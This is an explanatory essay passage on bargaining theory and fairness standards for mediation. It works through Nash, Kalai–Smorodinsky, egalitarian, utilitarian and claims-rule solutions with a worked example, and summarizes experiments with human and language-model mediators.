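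Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian analyzed a subtler lie in *Distortion of Preferences and the Nash Theory of Bargaining* (1979). Suppose Ana and Ben were dividing $90,000 in cash instead of a machine. Ben values every dollar equally. Ana is cautious and would be as happy with a certain $22,500 as with a coin toss for the whole $90,000. Her utility could then be the square root of her money, which is 150 for $22,500 and 300 for $90,000.

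If both are honest, the Nash product is highest when Ana gets $30,000 and Ben $60,000. The product rises by the same percentage as either person's utility. One percent more money raises Ben's utility by 1% but Ana's by only about half a percent, so the product keeps rising as money moves to Ben until he has twice as much as Ana. If Ana claims that she too values every dollar equally, she gets $45,000, which is $15,000 more than if she admits she is cautious. If Ben also reported caution, the same lie would raise her share from $45,000 to $60,000.

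Crawford and Varian showed that this holds generally when two people divide a single good by Nash's formula and neither may claim to enjoy risk. Each does best to claim that every unit is worth the same, whatever the other says. Both therefore make this claim and split the good equally, whatever their real preferences, so the interviews don't affect the outcome. The algorithm in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* avoids this particular problem because its mediator learns only the direction in which each party would most like to change the current proposal. For Ana, that direction is more money for herself, however cautious she is.

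When there are several issues, a party can gain by feigning interest in what the other side wants. Suppose Ana and Ben must divide a storeroom and a stock of spare parts, and can split either of them. Ana's honest points are 80 for the storeroom and 20 for the parts, and Ben's are the reverse. Maximizing the Nash product gives each of them the item they value more, worth 80 points. If Ana instead reports 40 for the storeroom and 60 for the parts, she gets the whole storeroom and a sixth of the parts. By their honest points, she now has about 83 and Ben has 67. By her reported points she has only 50, so she appears to have done worse than he did.

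Ana can only try this if she knows that Ben wants the parts, so a mediator has good reason to keep the interviews confidential. It is also risky for her, because if Ben feigns an interest in the storeroom at the same time, they may end up with a worse trade than if they had both been honest.

Ana and Ben know each other's daily earnings, so in the original example neither can lie about them. If the figures were private, the rule would determine which lie was profitable. Under Ben's rule, Ana would want to understate her earnings. If she reported $1,000 a day instead of $2,000, she would get 42 days instead of 28 and actually earn $84,000. Under Ana's rule, Ben would want to overstate his, because reporting anything above $2,000 would get him his full 72 days. If a mediator announces a rule and then asks for the figures, each party can tell which way to lie, so the mediator should ask for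 invoices.

### When to step in and what to say

During a joint conversation, a mediator has to decide after every message whether to speak. Early research on language models left this decision out. For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 disputes of four messages each, and the mediator always had to respond to the fourth. GPT-4o chose from a list of 13 kinds of intervention from Canada's Department of Justice, such as suggesting a break, narrowing the issues or shifting the focus from the past to the future. Evaluators who did not know which choices came from the model rated its choice as good as a person's or better in 62% of the disputes. They rated the wording of its message as good or better in 84%.

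The human mediators in this comparison were the researchers themselves, none of whom had experience in mediation, and they sometimes took sides. In a dispute about an embarrassing photograph on social media, the human mediator told one party that keeping it up was illegal and that they must delete it. GPT-4o suggested posting a picture that both found funny. The evaluators understandably preferred the model's message, but a person who wants a humiliating picture taken down may not consider a funnier one a neutral compromise.

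*CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell when a mediator should step in. The study used a language model to generate 1,661 conversations between people from different countries, each with a conflict over values that starts at a known point. In one, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore disagree about what makes a good neighbor. Six models read test conversations of ten turns and picked the turn at which to step in. Guessing among the six possible turns would be right about 17% of the time. The models were right between 11% and 36% of the time, and five of the six usually picked a turn that was too early. Asking the models to reason step by step made five of them worse.

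The models seemed to favor early turns whatever the conversation contained. Most chose turns with fewer verbal signs of conflict than the other turns. Three of the models improved to between 92% and 98% after training on the benchmark, though the training conversations were made in the same way as the test conversations.

Lee and colleagues also tested the models' replies when they intervened at the right moment. The right reply depends on whether someone doesn't notice a cultural difference, feels threatened by it, or insists that everybody is the same underneath. Without written guidance on these cases, all six models' replies did less to move people towards accepting the difference than the benchmark's reference replies did. Guidance helped every model on this measure, but only a little. In three models whose internal activity the researchers could examine, a simple classifier identified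 the right case from that activity about 95% of the time before the reply began. So the models had apparently recognized the kind of problem but didn't respond accordingly.

All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the conversations are synthetic, so these error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The benchmark is also of limited use for learning how to mediate disputes about fairness, because a reply succeeds if the listener comes to see the other culture's view as an equally valid alternative. Ana and Ben could each see the other's standard as equally valid and still want different numbers of days.

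### An AI mediator in a heated dispute

Hale and Gratch gave newer models control over both timing and wording. They recruited 164 people online to play the seller of the jersey. The buyer, played by GPT-4o, had bought it for a sick nephew and believed the wrong one had arrived. The seller thought the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. They could also argue about apologies. Fifty-five sellers had an AI mediator, 50 had a human one from the same recruitment site, and 59 had none.

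After each message, GPT-5-mini rated the need for the mediator to step in from one to ten, and if the rating was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message. The human mediators read nearly the same instructions, which listed reasons to intervene such as personal attacks, deadlock and misunderstanding. Both kinds of mediator could see the parties' points. The AI spoke about seven times per conversation and the humans about six.

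The clearest result is that the sellers' messages showed less anger, fear and sadness after the AI intervened. Their combined score, as rated by GPT-4.1, fell from 0.24 to 0.18. It did not fall significantly when human mediators intervened. The sellers might have calmed down anyway, since a mediator tends to step in when emotions are at their worst. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5-mini mark when it would have intervened in the unmediated disputes, and found no significant fall at those points either.

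The model's scores are less reliable. When other people rated a sample of the messages, their ratings correlated moderately with the model's for anger (0.58), but barely for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). The result is therefore best read as a finding about anger, although the result for anger alone just missed statistical significance.

The AI mediator also appeared to help people find trades. It suggested one at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Hale and Gratch measured how far the two parties' priorities differed, and so how much they could gain by trading. As the potential gain rose, so did the AI's advantage over the human mediators in joint points, but the result was marginal (p = 0.056). The pattern was clearer in the sellers' own points (p = 0.04) and not reliable in the buyers' (p = 0.16).

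Someone walked away from 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, compared with 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance in a sample this small (p = 0.53), so the experiment does not show that the AI helped people settle.

The human mediators were novices, and trained ones might have done much better. Every buyer was a language model, which may respond to another model's suggestions more readily than an angry customer would. The sellers assigned the points that determined their bonus, which gave them some reason to put points on whatever looked easy to win. Hale and Gratch note that an AI that suggests a trade at more than a third of its opportunities is doing a good deal of evaluative mediation. A mediator of this kind should therefore ask the parties whether they want suggestions.

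### Better trades and the same disagreement

In one of the failed conversations, agreeing on the obvious trade did not end the argument about who had done wrong. A human mediator suggested a refund in exchange for the jersey, and both sides accepted. The seller also wanted an apology, but the buyer would not give one unless the seller admitted a mistake. The seller then refused to negotiate any further, and the buyer walked away.

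Ana and Ben could have the same experience. Suppose the mediator discovers that Ben can earn $1,500 instead of $1,000 on twelve particular days, and that Ana doesn't care which days she gets. Giving Ben those twelve days adds $6,000 to his income and costs her nothing. Their standards now recommend the following:

| Outcome | Ana's days | Ben's days | Ana earns | Ben earns | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
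| Ana's standard | 54 | 30 | $108,000 | $36,000 | $144,000 |
| Ben's standard | 30 | 54 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |

This is an improvement, because Ben earns $6,000 more than before under Ana's standard and both earn $4,000 more under Ben's. But the two standards are still 24 days apart, down from 26. Ana would lose $48,000 by accepting Ben's standard, and Ben would lose $24,000 by accepting hers.

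The usual measure of a good trade can favor one side of this argument. Hale and Gratch's joint points are the sum of the two parties' scores, and their human mediators earned a larger bonus for achieving more of the possible joint gain. Ana's standard is also the sum of the parties' results, so a mediator rewarded this way would not be neutral between her and Ben.

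## Calculating what each fairness standard recommends

A mediator that knows what each settlement is worth to each party can calculate what a given standard recommends. For Ana and Ben, four well-known bargaining solutions give four different answers, from the 54 days Ana wants to the 28 days Ben would give her.

### Four formulas and four divisions

Let *a* be Ana's payoff from a settlement and *b* be Ben's, in thousands of dollars. If Ana gets *x* days, then *a* = 2*x* and *b* = 84 − *x*, where *x* lies between 12 and 54. Their payoffs at the disagreement point, *a*₀ and *b*₀, are both zero here.

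The *utilitarian solution* picks the settlement with the largest sum of payoffs:

*a* + *b* = 2*x* + (84 − *x*) = 84 + *x*.

The sum grows with every day that goes to Ana, so this is her standard, with 54 days for her and 30 for Ben.

The *Nash solution* picks the settlement with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point:

(*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *b*₀) = 2*x*(84 − *x*).

Two numbers that add up to 84 have their largest product when they are equal, so Ana and Ben get 42 days each. She earns $84,000 and he earns $42,000. The product of their earnings, in thousands of dollars, is 84 × 42 = 3,528, compared with 3,240 for Ana's division and 3,136 for Ben's.

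Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rival that measures each party's gain against the most that party could hope for. Let *A* and *B* be the highest payoffs Ana and Ben could get from any settlement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* is the point on the Pareto frontier where

(*a* − *a*₀)/(*A* − *a*₀) = (*b* − *b*₀)/(*B* − *b*₀).

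Ana's best result is $108,000 and Ben's is $72,000, so 2*x*/108 = (84 − *x*)/72. Multiplying out gives 144*x* = 9,072 − 108*x*, so *x* = 36. Ana earns $72,000 and Ben earns $48,000, which is two thirds of the best result for each of them.

The *egalitarian solution*, from Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, gives both parties the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible:

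*a* − *a*₀ = *b* − *b*₀.

If both of them would get nothing without an agreement, this is Ben's standard, which gives Ana 28 days and Ben 56.

| Solution | Ana's days | Ben's days | Ana earns | Ben earns | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 54 | 30 | $108,000 | $30,000 | $138,000 |
| Nash | 42 | 42 | $84,000 | $42,000 | $126,000 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 36 | 48 | $72,000 | $48,000 | $120,000 |
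| Egalitarian | 28 | 56 | $56,000 | $56,000 | $112,000 |

The Nash solution gives Ana 42 days, which is close to the 41-day midpoint between her proposal and Ben's only by coincidence. If Ana could use only 48 days, the midpoint would fall to 38, but the Nash solution would still give her 42.

### What the axioms require

Economists usually compare these formulas by the *axioms* they satisfy, which are properties that a formula should have in every dispute. Five axioms distinguish the four formulas, and *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) sets out which formulas satisfy each one.

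*Efficiency* requires a settlement on the Pareto frontier. *Symmetry* requires equal payoffs when the parties are in interchangeable positions. *Independence of scale* means that changing the units or the zero point of one party's utility does not change the actual settlement. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* means that removing options other than the chosen one does not change the choice. *Monotonicity* means that better opportunities shouldn't hurt anyone. In its strong form, no party loses when the set of possible settlements grows. Kalai and Smorodinsky's weaker form guarantees this for a party only when the growth leaves the other party's best possible result unchanged.

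| Axiom | Utilitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Symmetry | Yes, if ties break evenly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of scale | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Monotonicity | No | No | Weaker form | Strong form |

A "no" in this table can cost someone money. Suppose again that Ana can use at most 48 days. The Kalai–Smorodinsky division of 36 days for Ana and 48 for Ben is still possible, but the formula no longer selects it. Ana's best result is now $96,000, so equal proportions give her 33.6 days and Ben 50.4, or 70% of the best result for each. Ana loses 2.4 days because she can't use more than 48, even though the formula gave her only 36 before that limit.

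The Nash solution has a different flaw, which is that an offer of extra money to one party can leave him with less. Suppose a local fund promises to top up Ben's earnings to $40,000 if he and Ana reach an agreement that leaves him with less than that. If Ana takes 54 days, she earns $108,000 and Ben ends up with $40,000. The product is 4,320, which exceeds the old maximum of 3,528, so the Nash solution now selects this division. Ben used to get $42,000, so the fund's offer lowers his payoff by $2,000. If the parties can also choose between divisions by tossing coins, his expected loss shrinks to about $1,400. Kalai and Smorodinsky's formula would not have lowered his payoff.

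Each side has an argument for the axiom it keeps. Nash imagined two people who would agree on a fair bargain from a wide range of possibilities. He thought they should be willing to promise in advance not to look outside a narrower range that contains that bargain. The usual reply is that an option can matter without being chosen, because it shows how much a party is giving up. If Ana accepts 36 days, she gives up a third of what she could have had when she can use 54, but nothing when she can use only 36.

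The egalitarian solution can leave the machine idle. If Ana could use only 20 days, she would earn at most $40,000, and strict equality would stop Ben at 40 days, leaving 24 unused. A mediator can fix this by maximizing the smaller payoff first and then the larger one, which would give Ben the idle days but make the earnings unequal. The utilitarian solution never wastes a productive day, but it can give one party far less when the other's prospects improve. Ben would get his full 72 days if Ana earned $900 a day, but he gets only 30 when she earns $2,000.

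### Why only one formula fits Nash's axioms

Nash required efficiency, symmetry, independence of scale and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and proved that only his formula has all four. The proof is short enough to work through using the example of Ana and Ben.

The division with the largest product gives Ana 84 and Ben 42. Independence of scale allows a change of units, so we can divide Ana's payoffs by 84 and Ben's by 42, which makes this division worth 1 to each of them. In the new units, Ana's payoff is *x*/42 and Ben's is 2 − *x*/42, so their payoffs total 2 in every settlement that keeps the machine busy.

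A bigger problem would allow every pair of payoffs adding up to 2 or less, ignoring the fact that Ana can use only 54 days and Ben only 72. This bigger problem is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency require the solution (1, 1). The real problem is part of the bigger one and still contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives its solution must also be (1, 1). Changing the units back gives $84,000 and $42,000.

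The frontier is a straight line in this example, but the argument also works when it is curved. If the largest product is 1 × 1, no settlement can have a total above 2. If one did, the parties could agree on a lottery between that settlement and (1, 1), and if the chance of that settlement were small enough, the product of their expected payoffs would exceed 1.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's formula has a similar proof, but it starts from a smaller problem instead of a bigger one. If each party's best possible result counts as 1, their solution here gives two thirds to each. The smaller problem contains only the settlements that the parties can reach by mixing four outcomes: no agreement, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (⅔, ⅔). It is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry select (⅔, ⅔). Putting the other settlements back leaves both parties' best results at 1, so by the weaker form of monotonicity neither party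 may end up with less. Since (⅔, ⅔) is already on the real frontier, neither can get more without the other getting less, so the solution remains (⅔, ⅔).

Nash's proof needs the symmetry axiom to single out one division. Kıbrıs describes a family of weighted Nash solutions that satisfy all the other axioms. If Ana's gain has a weight of *p* and Ben's has 1 − *p*, the formula maximizes *a*^*p* × *b*^(1 − *p*), and Ana gets 84*p* days as long as both can use their shares. A weight of about 0.64 gives her 54 days, and a weight of one third gives her 28. Either party's favorite division is therefore "the Nash solution" for some choice of weights, so a mediator that reports a Nash solution should also report the weights.

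### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The scale of each party's utility is arbitrary, so the mediator could just as well count each of Ana's dollars as half a point or a quarter of a point. Doing so would greatly change what two of the four solutions recommend. The table shows Ana's days followed by Ben's, with each of Ben's dollars always worth one point.

| Points per dollar for Ana | Utilitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
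|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 / 30 | 42 / 42 | 36 / 48 | 28 / 56 |
| ½ | any efficient division | 42 / 42 | 36 / 48 | 42 / 42 |
| ¼ | 12 / 72 | 42 / 42 | 36 / 48 | 54 / 30 |

At half a point per dollar, a day is worth 1,000 points to either party. The utilitarian total is therefore the same whoever gets it, and the egalitarian solution gives them 42 days each. At a quarter of a point per dollar, the egalitarian solution gives Ana the 54 days she wanted, though her 27,000 points are still fewer than Ben's 30,000. The utilitarian solution gives her only 12 days.

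The two formulas respond in opposite ways when money does less for Ana. A utilitarian gives the days to Ben, who gets more out of them, while an egalitarian gives Ana extra days to make up for how little each one does for her. So if Ben argues that he is poorer and every dollar matters more to him, he strengthens his case under Ana's utilitarian standard and weakens it under his own egalitarian one.

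Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, places this split at the core of bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions treat utilities as numbers that only describe one person's choices, while the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions treat them as amounts of something real, such as willingness to pay. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, noted that negotiators may compare utilities for efficiency, to make the total as large as possible, or for equity, to share the benefit, and Ana and Ben each do a different one of these.

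Many disputes have no common unit like the dollars in this one. A system that estimates each party's utility separately, as Mediator.ai does, can calculate the Nash solution without one, but it can't calculate Ana's standard or Ben's until someone decides how many of Ana's points equal one of Ben's. Interviews about each party's own preferences can't determine that exchange rate. If a designer chooses the Nash solution simply because the available data are enough to compute it, the parties have no reason to find that choice persuasive.

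### The machine as a claims problem

The mediator could also ignore earnings and treat the case as two claims on a limited number of days. Ana can use 54 days and Ben 72, for a total of 126, but only 84 are available. *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys the rules proposed for such shortages, some of which are very old.

The *proportional rule*, which Thomson traces to Aristotle, gives each person the same fraction of their claim. Since the 84 days available are two thirds of the 126 claimed, Ana gets 36 days and Ben gets 48.

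*Equal awards* gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody receives more than they claimed. Both claims are above 42, so Ana and Ben get 42 days each. *Equal losses* makes everyone give up the same amount, except that nobody falls below zero. The shortage is 42 days, so each gives up 21, which leaves Ana with 33 days and Ben with 51. Thomson credits both rules to the twelfth-century scholar Maimonides.

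The *contested-garment rule* comes from the Babylonian Talmud. Two people hold a garment, and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The second person has conceded half, so they split only the other half equally, and the first person ends up with three quarters. Ana claims 54 of the 84 days and so concedes 30 to Ben. He claims 72 and concedes 12 to her. They split the remaining 42 days equally, so Ana gets 12 + 21 = 33 days and Ben gets 30 + 21 = 51. *Game theoretic analysis of a bankruptcy problem from the Talmud* (Aumann and Maschler, 1985) uses this principle to explain three bankruptcy rulings in the Talmud that do not follow proportional division.

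Equal losses and the contested-garment rule agree here because neither person claims more days than are available. If the machine were available for only 60 days, Ben, who claims 72, would concede nothing to Ana, while she would still concede 6 days to him. The contested-garment rule would then give Ana 27 days and Ben 33, while equal losses would give them 21 and 39. The contested-garment figures are also the average result of a coin toss in which the winner takes every day they can use and the loser takes what is left. In the original problem, Ana would get either 54 or 12 days, an average of 33.

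Two of these three divisions have already appeared among the bargaining solutions, and this is no accident. Dagan and Volij (1993), in *The Bankruptcy Problem*, showed how to turn a claims problem into a bargaining problem and recover old claims rules by applying standard bargaining solutions to it. Giménez-Gómez, Osório and Peris (2015), in *From Bargaining Solutions to Claims Rules*, build on this work and set out several of the matches:

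| Claims rule | Matching bargaining solution | Ana's days | Ben's days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | Nash, starting from nothing | 42 | 42 |
| Proportional, with no claim counted above the total available | Kalai–Smorodinsky, starting from nothing | 36 | 48 |
| Contested garment | Nash, starting from the conceded days | 33 | 51 |

The last match is easy to check. If Ana already has the 12 days Ben concedes and he already has the 30 she concedes, the Nash solution maximizes the product of what they gain beyond that:

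(*x* − 12)(84 − *x* − 30) = (*x* − 12)(54 − *x*).

This is largest halfway between 12 and 54, at 33. The contested-garment rule therefore amounts to Nash's formula with a different starting point. But if Ana and Ben fail to agree, the machine stands idle and neither gets the conceded days, so a mediator who uses the rule treats those days as guaranteed when they aren't.

Giménez-Gómez and colleagues also show that the egalitarian solution becomes the proportional rule if a party's payoff is the fraction of their claim that they receive. Ben could therefore believe in equality and still accept 48 days instead of 56, if he wanted to equalize the share of each person's needs that the machine meets.

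A mediator also has to decide what counts as a claim. The calculations above treat the most days each party could use as that party's claim, but Ben has asked for only 56. With claims of 54 and 56, the proportional rule gives Ana about 41.2 days and Ben about 42.8. Ben would lose more than five days because he asked for what he thought was fair instead of everything he could use. A program that treats opening demands as claims will penalize this restraint, and parties who know how it works will soon stop limiting their demands to what they think is fair.

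### The power to walk away

All of the bargaining calculations so far start from a disagreement point of zero for both parties. Suppose instead that Ana has other work lined up and would earn $20,000 if the talks failed. She would give up this work if they reached an agreement. The machine is exactly as productive as before, and so are she and Ben. But the Nash solution now maximizes

(2*x* − 20)(84 − *x*),

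which is largest when *x* is 47. Ana earns $94,000 and Ben earns $37,000. She has gained $10,000 and he has lost $5,000 because of a job that she will never do. If Ben had the outside offer instead, the formula would give him 52 days and $52,000, which is also a gain of $10,000.

| Solution | No outside offer | Ana has $20,000 outside |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 54 / 30 | 54 / 30 |
| Nash | 42 / 42 | 47 / 37 |
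| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 36 / 48 | 38.1 / 45.9 |
| Egalitarian | 28 / 56 | 34.7 / 49.3 |

The egalitarian solution and Ben's standard now recommend different splits. Kalai's formula equalizes gains over the disagreement point, so it gives Ana credit for her $20,000. Ben wants equal earnings, so he would still give her 28 days. If Ben says "equal", the mediator should ask whether he means equal gains or equal earnings.

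The main objection to using these formulas as standards of fairness is that all of them except the utilitarian solution take the disagreement point as given and build it into the result, however the parties came by it. Someone with savings, a second job or a good lawyer can walk away with little loss, so the formula gives them a larger share. Kıbrıs points out that a settlement needs everyone's consent, whereas any single party can bring about disagreement. Being able to withstand a breakdown therefore gives a party power over the other side. People can also acquire this power deliberately. Ana might look for other work mainly to improve her share, or try to make sure that Ben had none.

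Fear of a breakdown has a similar effect. Kıbrıs reports a general result that under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a party does better when the opponent is more risk-averse. When Ana and Ben were dividing $90,000 in cash and Ana was more cautious, the Nash solution gave her $30,000. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give her about $34,400, still far from half. People with little money have good reason to be cautious, so in practice these formulas may give less to those who are already worse off.

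The standard reply is that an agreement which ignores outside options may not hold. If Ana could earn $60,000 elsewhere, she would lose money by accepting Ben's proposal of $56,000 and would probably leave. The utilitarian solution could fail for Ben in the same way, because it doesn't depend on the disagreement point. It would give him $30,000 even if he could get $40,000 elsewhere.

This reply is correct, but it shows only that a settlement must give each party at least what they would get by leaving. When Ana's outside offer is $20,000, every division in the table easily meets that requirement. Even Ben's standard pays her $56,000, so stability is no reason to raise her from 42 days to 47. *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) examines a formula that uses outside options only as a floor. This *deal-me-out solution* divides the money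 equally unless someone would do better by leaving, in which case that person receives exactly what they would get by leaving and the other party keeps the rest. With $60,000 available elsewhere, Ana would get 30 days and Ben 54, whereas the Nash solution would give her all 54 days she can use.

Ana might be tempted to leave a deal that gives her only what she would get by leaving, so a mediator might sensibly add a margin. But a small margin would be enough, and the 24-day difference between those two recommendations is a reward for her bargaining position.

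As Kıbrıs notes, the formulas give the same answer to any two disputes with the same possible payoffs and the same disagreement point. So they also leave out whether Ana trained for years or inherited her contract, and who looked after the machine. If Ana or Ben thinks such facts matter, the mediator has to account for them in some other way, for example by treating them as a claim.

### What people do in the laboratory

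Kıbrıs writes that a bargaining solution can be read as a prediction of what the parties will agree to, which is how Nash meant it, or as advice of the kind an arbitrator might give. Experiments can test the prediction but are less helpful to a mediator judging the advice, although a recommendation that people routinely reject isn't much use.

Navarro and Veszteg brought 210 people, nearly all of them students, into laboratories in Paris and Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, and the researchers paid a euro cent or a yen for every egg the hens laid. The players could freely exchange offers and messages and see what each other would earn. If they failed to agree, each kept a fixed smaller number of hens. Over as many as twelve rounds with changing partners, the researchers varied how many eggs each player's hens laid, how many hens each would keep without a deal,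 and whether a heavy tax applied above a certain income.

About 86% of the pairs reached an agreement, and 99% of those agreements used all the hens, as efficiency requires. In the one round where both players were in identical positions, 86% of the Paris pairs and 93% of the Tokyo pairs divided the hens equally, as symmetry requires.

The players' choices strongly violated independence of scale. In one round, one player's hens laid two eggs each and the other's laid one, the same ratio as Ana's and Ben's daily earnings. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the extra eggs should make no difference and each player should get 75 hens. The players most often gave 50 hens to the player whose hens laid two eggs and 100 to the other, so that both earned the same, as Ben would have chosen.

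The taxes tested the other two axioms. A tax only on earnings above the players' usual level had little effect on the agreements, which fits independence of irrelevant alternatives. A tax that ruled out the usual agreement lowered the taxed player's earnings, which fits monotonicity. This support is limited, because anyone who simply aims for equal money will satisfy both axioms without having any opinion about them.

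Outside options mattered much less than Nash's formula predicts. For every extra hen a player would keep if talks broke down, the formula gives that player half a hen more in an agreement. Navarro and Veszteg estimate that the actual increase was about a tenth of a hen in most rounds, and roughly three tenths in rounds where equal earnings would leave someone worse off than walking away. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, describe it as a recurring puzzle that people exploit a strong position less than theory predicts.

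Some players accepted less than they would have had by leaving. In one round, the stronger player could leave with 180 and the weaker with 30, while equal earnings would give them 100 each. In just over half of the agreements in that round, someone took less than they could have left with. Theorists have generally considered this too irrational to need discussion. But equal division became rare when it would have cost a player 62% or more of what they could get by leaving.

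These results complicate the claim that a settlement has to respect outside options to hold. In 64% of the pairs that failed to agree, the weaker player refused to earn less than the stronger one, even though the stronger player's first offer would have paid the weaker one more than a breakdown. If a mediator recommends the Nash division, Ben could reject $37,000 for the same reason and end up with nothing.

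Equal division was the most common agreement overall. When Navarro and Veszteg measured how far each formula's predictions were from all of the agreements, deal-me-out came closest, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions did poorly. The axiom that did worst was scale invariance. In a later laboratory study, *On scale invariance*, Navarro and Veszteg call it a simplifying assumption that theorists often use to characterize bargaining solutions. It is convenient because it lets an economist describe a deal in hens, hours or wages without asking how much the parties earn from them.

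The hen experiment doesn't show that most people are on Ben's side. The researchers assigned the productive hens at random, so nobody had done anything to deserve them, and the average player in Paris earned only about €18, including a show-up fee. Gächter and Riedl's quiz winners, who had at least earned their advantage, got about 60% of the budget in their agreements. Players in the hen experiment could also see each other's earnings, which made it easy to aim for equal money. Two people who knew only the number of hens would more naturally settle on 75 each. The same may be true of Ana and Ben, so a mediator who puts both parties' earnings in a table probably makes Ben's standard more attractive.

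### What the axioms can settle

Axioms help a mediator show parties what they commit themselves to when they use a vague word like "fair." Ana may never have considered that her standard violates monotonicity. The mediator can show her that if Ben's daily earnings rose to $2,500, she would fall from 54 days to 12, even though her own work hadn't changed. She may accept that result and keep her standard with a better understanding of it, or she may decide she wants a guaranteed minimum for each party, which would change her standard somewhat. Ben can consider the 24 idle days in the same way.

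But the axioms don't settle which standard Ana and Ben should adopt. Nash's four axioms rule out both of their standards, because changing the scale of one person's utility can change which division has the largest total or gives equal earnings. A mediator who presents 42 days each as the result of four reasonable assumptions has therefore already decided that it is illegitimate to compare Ana's dollars with Ben's, the one thing they both think fairness requires. Each of them could reasonably answer that the assumption is wrong. They would then be arguing about axioms instead of days, and they would need a way to choose among solutions that doesn't depend on either of them winning that argument.

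## Reaching a settlement when each party rejects the other's standard

Ana and Ben have heard each other's reasons and seen what the formulas recommend, and each still holds to their own standard of fairness. The mediator can still look for a procedure that both would accept, as two football captains who both want to kick off accept a coin toss. Several such procedures exist, and Ana could get fewer than 28 days or as many as 54, depending on which one they use.

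### Looking for a standard on both lists

The mediator can begin by asking each party which standards they would accept besides the one they prefer. If both name the same standard, they can use it. Stastny and colleagues tested this idea on computer programs that learn to play games.

Each program of the main type learned to cooperate in the way that scored best on one welfare function and to punish a partner that cheated. The researchers trained programs separately and then paired them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, the pairs cooperated. In games that allow normative disagreement, pairs trained on the same welfare function did slightly worse than programs trained together, and pairs trained on different functions did much worse.

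In one of these games, two players collect coins on a grid. They can take some coins only by moving together, and doing so produces the highest total but benefits one player more. Under a welfare function that penalizes inequality, the other player may sometimes take a coin alone. Some programs classified such moves as cheating and punished them, although the partner was only following a different impartial standard. Ana would make the same mistake if she treated Ben's request for equal earnings as an attempt to cheat her.

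The researchers then gave each program a list of welfare functions instead of just one. If a partner seemed to be following a different function, the program picked again at random from its own list, and it punished only behavior it still classified as cheating. With this change, coordination failed only when the two lists shared no function.

However, a program that accepted either the total or the inequality-averse function always ended up with the inequality-averse one when its partner accepted nothing else. Stastny and colleagues regard this as a basic trade-off, in which a party that accepts more standards fails to reach agreement less often but is easier for a rigid partner to exploit. Their programs had access to each other's payoffs and used short lists that the researchers had written, so the experiments show how the trade-off works but not how often people would face it.

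Ana and Ben each list one standard, and the two differ. Suppose Ana could also accept the Nash solution, which gives her 42 days, and Ben could accept either that or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives her 36. They would settle on the Nash solution. If Ana could accept the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution too and said so, they would share two standards, and a coin toss between them would give her 39 days on average, three fewer than if she had kept it off her list. If both parties respond by shortening their lists, the lists may not overlap, leaving the machine idle. The mediator can collect the lists privately and reveal only the standards they share, but Ana may still guess that Ben will accept something in the middle.

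It may not matter much which middle standard they share. In *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, Steinerberger (2026) set aside the axioms and measured how far apart the solutions are. Those of Nash, Kalai and Smorodinsky, and Howard Raiffa were close together, while the utilitarian solution had problematic cases. Raiffa's method, from 1953, starts by giving each party half of their best possible result, which is 27 days for Ana and 36 for Ben. They then split the remaining 21 days equally, so she gets 37.5 and he gets 46.5. The three solutions therefore give Ana between 36 and 42 days. If each party can accept any of the three, they have only 6 days left to settle, compared with the 26 days between her standard and Ben's.

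### Accepting an unfair deal at a price

A shared list can't protect Ana from someone who only pretends to have a short one. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a rule for cooperating with people who honestly disagree about fairness without rewarding people who fake a disagreement. Under his rule, a party should accept a deal it thinks unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal the first party thinks fair.

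The post's example is a prisoner's dilemma played four times. The players get (12,12) if both always cooperate and (8,8) if neither ever does. The first player thinks (12,12) is fair, but the second thinks (11,13) is. If the first player accepted (11,13), the second would gain a point by having a different idea of fairness, which would give other players a reason to adopt similar ideas. The first player can safely accept (10,11), because the second then gets 11 instead of the 12 available under (12,12). The second player can also safely accept it, because the first gets 10 instead of the 11 available under (11,13). Both players still get more than the 8 they would get if neither cooperated.

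Yudkowsky suggests that each side prepare a series of such concessions, starting from the outcome it considers fair. For example, a side might start at (100,100), then accept (98,99), then (96,98). Each step reduces the other side's payoff, even if it reduces the conceding party's payoff more.

Under this rule, Ana may accept less than $108,000 only if Ben earns less than $30,000, and Ben may accept less than $56,000 only if Ana earns less than $56,000. They could agree that she uses the machine for 27 days and he uses it for 29, leaving it idle for the other 28.

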